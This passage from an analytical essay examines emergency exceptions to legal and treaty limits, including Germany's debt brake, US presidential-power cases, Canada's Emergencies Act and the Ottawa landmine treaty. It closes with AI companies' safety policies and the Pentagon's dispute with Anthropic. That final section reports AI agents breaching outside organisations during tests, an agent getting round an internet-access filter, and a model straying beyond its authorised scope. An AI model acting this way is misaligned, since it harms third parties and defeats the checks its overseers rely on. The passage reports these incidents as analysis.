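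By early 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old, but the government had not explained what the fund's earlier emergency money had achieved or why the €60 billion had gone unspent. The fund's programmes also predated the pandemic. Higgs found that officials use crises to enact proposals they already had, and requiring a link between the emergency and the measure directly addresses this. Such a requirement would have helped in the Gulf of Mexico, where a finding that cited the war with Iran released oil leases that had not yet been sold.

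The ruling took €60 billion from the climate fund and contributed to the budget disputes that broke up the governing coalition a year later. In March 2025, with Russia still fighting in Ukraine and Europeans doubting American protection, parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the borrowing limit. The exemption also covers civil protection, the intelligence services and aid to countries under unlawful attack. The same amendment allowed a separate €500 billion infrastructure fund, with €100 billion of it set aside for the climate fund.

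The Christian Democrats led the change, although they had brought the 2023 case and had just campaigned on keeping the debt brake. They put it to the outgoing Bundestag because parties likely to oppose it would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one. It passed by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed.

The entrenchment partly worked. A government with a simple majority could not pass off climate spending as pandemic relief, and the later government had to win the votes of two-thirds of parliament in open debate. The defence exemption is less encouraging because it has no end date and needs no declaration of emergency, whereas the old clause required a new declaration each year. The court made the temporary route harder to use, which may have made a permanent exemption more attractive.

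### A wartime railway through New York's "forever wild" forest

Since 1895, New York's constitution has required the state to keep its Forest Preserve "forever" as wild forest. Amending the clause requires the approval of two successive legislatures and then a referendum. In 1930 New York's highest court enforced the clause against the state itself, stopping it from felling about 2,500 trees in the preserve for a bobsleigh run at the Lake Placid Winter Olympics.

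In 1942 the US Secretary of War decided that the country needed a railway to a mine at Tahawus, in the Adirondack Mountains, that produced the titanium ore ilmenite. Charles Morrison of the conservation group Protect the Adirondacks writes that better ore was available overseas but German submarines were a concern. About thirteen of the line's thirty miles crossed the preserve. The federal government took a "temporary easement" there, a right to use the land during the national emergency and for fifteen years afterwards.

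In *United States v. State of New York* (1947), New York accepted the railway as a wartime necessity and challenged only the easement's fifteen-year term. The state produced a letter in which an official of the federal agency running the line said the purpose was to recover the government's investment. Two of the three Second Circuit judges still upheld the easement, reasoning that saving public money is itself a public purpose and that it was the Secretary's job to weigh that saving against the forest. They also held that the state constitution could not block the easement, because valid federal action overrides state law.

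Judge Learned Hand dissented. He agreed that the wartime taking was right, even though it conflicted with the state constitution. But he argued that once the fighting had stopped, the government was using the land for a second purpose, salvage, which needed its own justification. He wanted a court to weigh the Treasury's interest against "the settled wishes of a State of thirteen million people" at trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

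President Truman ended the wartime emergency in April 1952, so the fifteen years should have run out in 1967, but the easement lasted longer. The rails were still there when Monroe (2012), who headed a review board for local governments in the Adirondacks, argued for new traffic on the dormant line. An opponent of one plan for the route wrote in the Adirondack Explorer that removing the rails would extinguish the easements, which assumes they were still in force. A drafter can borrow Hand's distinction by providing that a suspension ends when the particular need stated in it ends, and that any new purpose requires a new decision.

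### Whether the law grants the power

Courts enforce limits most firmly when they only have to interpret a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that a stoppage would endanger troops. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three without disputing that the army needed steel. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman returned the mills after the ruling, and the workers struck for 53 days.

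Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) has become the standard guide to disputes over presidential power. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Drafters of a safety statute therefore have a reason to state expressly that emergency orders do not override it. Without such a clause, a president can argue that Congress left the question open.

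The US Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) applied similar reasoning to tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump declared drug trafficking and trade deficits emergencies and imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner. Six of the nine justices held that the power to regulate did not include the power to tax. They pointed out that the Act never mentions tariffs, that Congress sets clear limits when it delegates tariff powers, and that no earlier president had read the Act this way. The majority did not need to decide whether trade deficits were an emergency.

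The six justices disagreed about how far the ruling extends. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates powers of great economic or political importance. They wrote that this applies to emergency statutes too. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The major questions reasoning therefore lacks a majority, although it would be more useful to someone challenging a production order that displaces safety law.

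An official who loses such a case may simply turn to another statute, as officials did when the Defense Production Act lapsed before the Gulf War. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act within hours of the ruling. The ruling still had an effect, because Section 122 caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

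Judges consider it their job to decide what a statute means, although they do not always agree, as the conflicting rulings on the Sable pipeline show.

### Whether the need is real

The Supreme Court was much more deferential to the military in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The US Navy was training with sonar off southern California, and had itself predicted that this would disturb marine mammals about 170,000 times. A lower court let the training continue on several conditions, including that crews switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Ninth Circuit thought the Navy could tolerate this because such sightings were fairly rare. The Supreme Court removed the shutdown rule and another condition the Navy disliked, because it held that the lower courts had given too little weight to senior officers who said the conditions would spoil the training. Chief Justice Roberts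 wrote that the balance of public interests was not "a close question".

In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Supreme Court held that the challengers had to show that irreparable harm was likely, not merely possible, and that even then the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law. A challenger can therefore have a good legal case and still fail to get an order that stops the activity. This matters most when the harm is irreversible, because winning the case later cannot undo it.

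British judges were also reluctant to question an emergency in 2004, when they considered the detention without trial of foreign terrorist suspects. Eight of the nine law lords deferred to the government's judgment that terrorism threatened the life of the nation. A large majority nevertheless ruled against the detentions. They found that the measure did not match the threat, because the law left British suspects at liberty even though the government thought some of them equally dangerous.

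Canadian courts have gone further. In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 restrictions blocked central Ottawa with lorries for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988, banning some assemblies and ordering banks to freeze protesters' accounts. Under the Act, a national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary, exceed a province's capacity or authority, and be something no other Canadian law can deal with effectively (CityNews, *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court*, 2026).

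A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met these conditions. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) upheld the ruling, finding that the government's decision was unreasonable and beyond its powers, and that the measures violated freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author helped one challenger's lawyers, quotes the judges at length. The judges accepted that courts owe the cabinet great deference on whether to act, but not on whether the conditions for acting exist. The Act required a threat of serious violence, and the judges refused to count economic damage as violence. Canada's intelligence service had found no threat to national security in the legal sense. Officials asked for a second assessment, but nobody prepared one before the proclamation. Police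 had cleared most of the blockades under ordinary law.

These courts could examine the need because Parliament had defined it in terms that judges understand and required the government to explain itself in writing. A vague condition, like the one behind the Gulf exemption, gives courts much less to examine. Still, the Canadian evidence concerned police work and a protest, which judges know more about than submarines, and the protest was long over. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau had also concluded in 2023 that the government did meet the test, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. The government complains that the courts relied on hindsight. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the appeal, and written arguments are due well into 2027, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada,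 et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

### Delay, standing and mootness

Even a successful lawsuit may come too late to protect anything.

| Measure | Question for the court | Winner | Time to ruling | Position by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Did any law allow it? | Steel companies | Under 8 weeks | Government still held the mills |
| US tariffs, 2025 | Does "regulate" include taxing? | Importers and states | About a year | Importers had paid over $130 billion |
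| German budget transfer, 2022 | Did the spending fit the emergency and its year? | Opposition members | 21 months | Government had planned around the money |
| Canadian emergency, 2022 | Did the facts meet the Act's conditions? | Challengers, with an appeal pending | 23 months to the first ruling | Government had ended the emergency after nine days |
| Tahawus easement, 1942 | How long could the government keep the land? | Federal government | Over 4 years | Railway built |
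| Navy sonar, 2007 | Should a court restrict the training? | Navy | About 21 months | Two months of training remained |

What happens while a case is pending can matter more than the final judgment. American courts left the tariffs in force during the appeals, and the German court refused in 2022 to freeze the €60 billion. Governments can repay money, so the case for delaying the start of a suspension is stronger where the harm is physical.

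Challengers also need standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two women objected to American support for foreign projects that threatened endangered animals. They had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to return, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case partly because they had no definite plans to do so. It also held that Congress could not remove the standing requirement by letting "any person" sue. A US statute that relies on citizens to enforce it therefore needs plaintiffs who are personally affected, such as people who drink the water or walk in the woods it protects, which makes it poorly suited to risks spread thinly over everybody.

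Other countries have looser rules on who can sue. Canadian courts turned away some challengers to the emergency declaration but let two civil liberties groups sue in the public interest. The German constitution lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members challenge a statute without showing any injury, and 197 members did so over the debt brake. A drafter who can amend a constitution should consider copying the German rule, because a parliamentary opposition has lawyers, money and a motive to sue.

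Lawsuits against emergency orders are especially likely to become moot before a court can review the orders, as the suit over Rice's whale did. Canada began requiring vaccination for air and rail passengers in late 2021 and dropped the rule in June 2022, days after lawyers finished cross-examining witnesses in the cases against it. According to Western Standard's *Supreme Court refuses to hear appeals by Peckford and Bernier over COVID*, the courts dismissed the challenges as moot, although the challengers' lawyers pointed out that the transport minister had threatened to bring the rule back. American judges may still hear a moot dispute if it is likely to recur but always ends too soon for a ruling, and Canadian judges have discretion to decide moot cases.

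The Emergencies Act offers a partial remedy by requiring a public inquiry after every use. The government cannot avoid the inquiry by ending the emergency early. Evidence from the Rouleau inquiry later helped the challengers in court, even though Rouleau himself sided with the government. Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024) notes that the Federal Court did not accept the inquiry as a substitute for judicial review. A dispute can also continue after the order ends if someone claims compensation for a loss it caused, unless the emergency law has granted immunity to whoever caused the loss.

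## Treaties that bar withdrawal during war

A country can amend its own constitution if enough of its politicians agree, as Germany did in 2025 when it exempted defence spending from the debt brake. A treaty is harder to change because other countries have to agree as well. But most treaties let a member leave after giving notice, and a member is most likely to want to leave a weapons treaty when it is at war. Under the 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel landmines, a member that gives notice during a war stays bound until the fighting is over. In 2025 Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion, tried to suspend its obligations under the treaty anyway.

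### How treaties let members leave

Members of the Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and no country may join with reservations, which would exempt it from parts of the treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

Article 20 lets a member leave if it explains its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. But a member that "is engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end remains bound until that conflict is over. This applies whether or not the conflict involves mines, and regardless of who started it.

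| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Position of a country at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | "Extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests" | Free to leave |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | The same | Free to leave |
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | One year | None | A notice given during a conflict has no effect until peace is concluded and prisoners have gone home |
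| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Six months | Any, explained in full | Bound until the conflict ends, if it is at war when the notice expires |

The Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians, bar a country from withdrawing during a war only if it was already at war when it gave notice. A government that expected to invade its neighbour could therefore give notice a year ahead and be free of the rules when its troops crossed the border, or soon afterwards. The Ottawa Convention prevents this by barring withdrawal if the country is at war when the notice period ends. No state has ever withdrawn from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so their restriction has not been tested.

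The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much easier to leave, because each country decides for itself whether its supreme interests justify withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Ottawa Convention both ban the weapons they cover "under any circumstances", but the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country at war leave after 90 days. Drafters of an absolute ban therefore still have to decide how members may leave the treaty.

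### The withdrawals of 2025

No country left the Ottawa Convention in its first 26 years in force. Abramson (2026) recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving in March 2025, and that Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security.

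The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention allowed the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland to withdraw because they were at peace. According to the convention's *Final report* (2025), the Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each state's obligations ended six months after its notice, with Poland's ending last, on 20 February 2026. If Russia had attacked Poland in January 2026, Poland would have remained bound until the war ended.

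Ukraine could not use this route because it was already at war. On 29 June, two days after the Baltic notices, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw from the treaty, but a notice of withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. The government instead sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty, which passed on 15 July with 299 of the 334 members present voting for it and none against. On 18 July Ukraine notified the UN that it had suspended the treaty from the day before, "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties". The notice gave no further reasons.

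### Ukraine's case

Ukraine mainly objected that the treaty bound only one side in the war. In Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, the foreign ministry argues that Russia gained an "asymmetric advantage" by using mines extensively since 2014 and on a mass scale since 2022. It adds that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right under the UN Charter to defend itself.

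Two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defend the suspension in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They point out that Ukraine cut its stockpile from 5.58 million mines in 2015 to 3.36 million in 2020, while already fighting Russia and Russian-backed forces in the east. In 2016 and 2018, Ukraine asked the treaty's members to address the problem of a non-member attacking a member. They say nobody responded.

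The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, claims that mines "will do nothing to help against Russia". Zavorotko and Plotnikov reply that Ukrainians had watched Russian mines stall their own army's offensive. That example is inconclusive because those minefields also held anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. The lawyers' stronger argument is that Ukrainians may reasonably accept some danger from their own mines to keep Russian forces out. Ukrainians know what mines do to farmers and children, but any land Russia captures will be full of unrecorded mines anyway.

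### Whether the law allowed suspension

The Vienna Convention of 1969 sets out the general law on making and ending treaties. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, examines its grounds for suspension and finds only one that might apply. The other members of the mine ban treaty had not consented, and no later treaty had replaced it. Ukraine could not rely on a breach by Russia, because Russia was not a party, and compliance had not become physically impossible.

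Under article 62, a state can leave or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. To try to meet these conditions, Ukraine's bill cited the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. According to the bill, Ukraine had relied on this assurance when it accepted the mine ban.

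Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reply in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025) that Ukraine could have foreseen some war, even if not this one. Kolb thinks this is the wrong test, because article 62 excludes only changes that the parties actually foresaw. He considers it arguable that the invasion qualifies under article 62, but reports that no international tribunal has accepted any claim of fundamental change since the Vienna Convention came into force.

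The text of the Ottawa Convention is the best evidence against Ukraine. Its drafters wrote a rule for members that are at war when their notice expires, so they plainly foresaw that a member might want to leave during a war. They could have copied the "supreme interests" clause, which covers a war that threatens a country's existence, but they chose a stricter rule. That choice weakens any reply from Ukraine that they had not imagined such a war. The content of Ukraine's obligations has also stayed the same. It still must not make or lay mines, although complying is now a far heavier burden.

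Kolb concludes that the right to withdraw might include a right to suspend, which is a smaller step. But he adds that suspension would then be subject to the same condition as withdrawal, so it could take effect only when the war was over.

Ukraine also didn't give the advance notice required by article 65 of the Vienna Convention. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other members and, unless the matter is specially urgent, wait at least three months for objections, but Ukraine announced a suspension that had already started. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, just inside the three months, and Norway and Colombia followed.

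### The International Law Commission's articles

Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves open any treaty question that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic conclude that Ukraine cannot rely on article 62 at all. Article 73 could also be read as leaving these questions to the rest of international law.

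In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles that is the fullest attempt to state the law on how war affects treaties. The articles do not bind states, but lawyers and courts use them as a guide. They start from the principle that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between the countries fighting each other. If a treaty has its own rules for wartime, those apply; otherwise, whether it continues depends on the kind of treaty and the scale of the conflict. The Commission lists types of treaty that would normally continue in whole or in part, including those on the laws of war, human rights and the environment.

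Article 14 of the Commission's text gives Ukraine a stronger argument for suspension than the Vienna Convention does, because it lets a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty as far as the treaty is incompatible with that defence. However, the Commission's commentary excludes provisions designed to apply in armed conflict, and a ban on using a weapon is clearly such a provision. Ukraine might have a better argument for suspending the ban on peacetime stockpiles, but stockpiled mines would be of little use if its army still could not lay them.

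### The members' answer

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, without Ukraine. After difficult negotiations, they affirmed in their final report that no member may suspend the treaty or its obligations. They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage with them further and invited it to a dialogue. They merely "noted with regret" the five withdrawals, which were lawful. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the report did not reflect how serious those withdrawals were.

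The members' decision not to accept Ukraine's suspension of the treaty matters most for the next country that wants to suspend it. If the members had said nothing, that country could have pointed to Ukraine as a precedent. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, warns in *States Parties Affirm* that accepting the suspension would have "opened a back door" for countries to drop their obligations in wartime.

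But the meeting cannot act as a court or punish anyone. On paper, article 20 makes the mine ban prohibitively hard to override during a war, but Ukraine faced only a few formal objections and one critical paragraph for overriding it. Most of the states that objected also condemned Russia's invasion and did not want to weaken Ukraine's defence.

### What happened to the mines

At the end of 2026, the treaty banning anti-personnel mines still bound Ukraine but not Poland, yet both countries were arming themselves with mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled anti-personnel mines in violation of the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that some were 3D-printed and that drones dropped others. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic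 manufacturers, starting in 2026. Finland intends to start producing one million in 2028.

Ukraine's conduct had begun to change before it gave notice of the suspension. It was already investigating reports that its forces had used rockets to scatter mines around Izium in 2022. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which the treaty forbids members to acquire. The suspension may therefore have followed the army's return to mines more than caused it.

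Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls Ukraine's violations the most serious in the convention's history, but stresses that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. It also reports a large increase in Ukrainian mine clearance during 2025. Although Ukraine claimed to have suspended the whole convention, it sent the members an updated clearance plan for their December meeting.

The bar on withdrawal still had some effect. Ukraine destroyed 2.2 million mines during the earlier, more limited phase of the war. It had another reason to do so, because old mines are dangerous to store, but stopping would at least have been easier if the treaty had let it leave in 2014. The other members also still can't supply mines to anyone, so Ukraine has to make its own or get them from countries outside the treaty. Poland's departure may widen that supply, because Polish officials have talked of exporting mines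 to allies.

The bar on withdrawal may also matter after the war. Because its suspension has no legal effect, Ukraine will not have to rejoin the treaty, whereas Poland would need a new political decision to do so. As of August 2026, Ukraine had not sent the UN a notice of withdrawal. In the note accompanying its bill, Ukraine promised to comply again, but only once the "threat of attack" had gone. A threat from Russia could outlast a ceasefire by decades, so this date is as easy to postpone as the one British ministers controlled under the 1942 Act on trade union practices.

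### Leaving before the war starts

A ban on withdrawal that applies only in wartime gives a government a reason to leave while it still can. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a 20% chance of invasion in the next ten years. It values having mines in that war at 100 and the damage to its reputation from leaving the treaty at 15. If it could leave after an invasion, it would do best to wait, because it would probably never need to leave. Under article 20, staying means giving up an expected benefit of 20% × 100 = 20, which is more than the reputational damage of 15, so the government leaves at once.

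If the chance of invasion were only 10%, the government would give up 10 by staying, and it would stay. The bar on wartime withdrawal therefore keeps governments that feel safe, but gives those most likely to be tempted to abandon the treaty later a reason to leave early. This fits what happened in 2025, when the five countries that left were all neighbours of Russia, while members such as Belgium and Mexico stayed.

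The bar on wartime withdrawal was probably not the only reason for the five withdrawals. Finland will need until 2028 to begin producing mines, and an army has to train before it can lay a minefield properly. A country that wanted mines on the first day of a war would therefore have to leave years earlier, even if the treaty had the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause. The bar added the risk of leaving too late. A government that might otherwise have watched Russia for another year had to consider that it could lose the option altogether if war came within six months of its notice.

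Kolb also raises the possibility that countries will refuse to join such treaties for fear of being caught at a disadvantage. Lebanon is a counterexample, because it joined the Ottawa Convention in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026) praises Lebanon's courage. Lebanon's army may also have expected little benefit from mines, in which case the country gave up little by accepting the bar on withdrawal.

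A longer notice period would not obviously help. It would stop a government from leaving the treaty in a brief panic, but a government that took the threat seriously would have to give notice even earlier.

### When the enemy has made no promise

Ukraine would have found the ban easier to keep if Russia had also been bound by it. Thailand and Cambodia, which fought on their border in 2025, are both members of the treaty. When mines injured Thai soldiers, Thailand could raise the matter under the treaty's compliance procedure, which brought in the president of the members' meeting and the UN Secretary-General. The procedure did not settle who had laid the mines, but Ukraine had no comparable way to pursue Russia.

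Britain, France and many other countries joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas, on the condition that it would stop binding them towards any enemy that broke it. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Historians often attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation. Japan did use gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas.

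Some countries keep an unconditional promise even when their enemy has made none. Armed groups in Colombia lay mines, yet Colombia has stayed in the Ottawa Convention and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of it. Colombia may find the ban easier to keep than Ukraine does because minefields are of little use to an army hunting guerrillas, and because those guerrillas are not about to conquer the country. A one-sided promise is hardest to keep when the enemy gains a large advantage from breaking the rule and the country's survival is at risk.

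A drafter could write a narrow exception for that situation. It might let a member use mines only against an invader that is outside the treaty and is using them itself. The member would have to map every minefield, report it to the other members and continue clearing land elsewhere. Such an exception would have given Ukraine a lawful way to keep part of its promise, and its neighbours less reason to leave in peacetime.

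Campaigners have good reasons to resist such a clause. Each government would decide for itself whether the conditions were met, and would have to keep a stock of mines, or a factory to make them, in case it needed the exception. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and with such a clause many members might have kept theirs. The exception would also depend on the enemy's conduct, while much of the harm would fall on the member's own people, since Ukrainian mines endanger Ukrainian farmers whether or not Russia has joined the treaty.

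## AI companies' safety commitments under competitive and military pressure

Ukraine complained that the mine ban bound it but not its enemy, and AI companies make a similar complaint about their safety promises. People often confuse two kinds of these promises. Under a development limit, a company stops training a model or withholds it from the public because it may be dangerous. Under a use limit, the company sells the model but forbids customers to use it for certain purposes. In 2026, competition put pressure on the companies' development limits, while the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic give up two use limits.

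### Promises to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could build the safeguards.

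From the start, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception that was much easier to meet. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the total risk.

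Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish its plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

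The argument has some force, because one company's pause does little good if its rivals release equally dangerous models a month later. But every company can say this about its rivals, so if it justifies one company in continuing, it justifies them all. The new condition also binds Anthropic mainly when stopping would do the company little harm, because a company with a long lead can lose some of it and stay ahead. Anthropic itself judges how long its lead is, much as each member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty judges whether its supreme interests justify leaving.

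In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

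OpenAI's emergency clause is better than those in many statutes. Outsiders can observe a rival's release, and the public acknowledgement makes a quiet retreat harder. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn. However, OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met, and an adjustment has no end date. The clause also lets the least careful company in the industry determine how far everyone else may relax their safeguards.

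### When companies did stop

Despite these exceptions, both companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

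On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

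OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run got round a filter meant to restrict its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

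Incidents and publicity seem to have done more than the written policies to prompt these pauses. Anthropic paused its training environments six months after deleting its pledge to pause, so it evidently did not need the pledge. The harm from suspending a rule is usually hard to see, but here a named victim had already been harmed. Hugging Face itself announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have dealt with the matter privately.

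The written policy may still have helped at OpenAI. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stronger controls. Staff had a recognised reason to stop because the threshold had been written in advance, though nobody can separate its effect from that of an attack three weeks earlier. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with limits on its cyber functions, so the threshold affected the terms of the release more than the decision to release.

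The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can act on a test result before anyone outside is harmed. But the news came just after two months of damaging incidents, and a model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, so the company may also have had reputational and commercial reasons to shelve it.

Stopping was less of a sacrifice than usual in other ways. The training pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. The two companies had similar embarrassments at about the same time, so neither lost ground to a rival that had avoided them. None of these cases shows what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a competitor continued.

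### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's use limits came under pressure from a customer, the Defense Department, which had used Claude since 2024 and awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic let military users do much that it forbade to others, including offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision.

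The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

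The department's main objection was that a private company should not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Its lead negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the department phone for permission if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

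Michael had a good point about the telephone call, because a commander cannot wait for a company's lawyers during an operation. Voters can also remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026) argues more generally that the military faces uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a strong reason for the military not to buy from such a supplier, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from doing so, especially as the department had accepted Anthropic's limits when it signed the contract.

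On 24 February, the day Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept the clause. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on use in the same week that its new policy loosened its limits on development. It cited competition as the reason for loosening the development limits, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the Pentagon had asked for that change.

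Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this wider ban. It also told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

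### Whether the Defense Production Act could have worked

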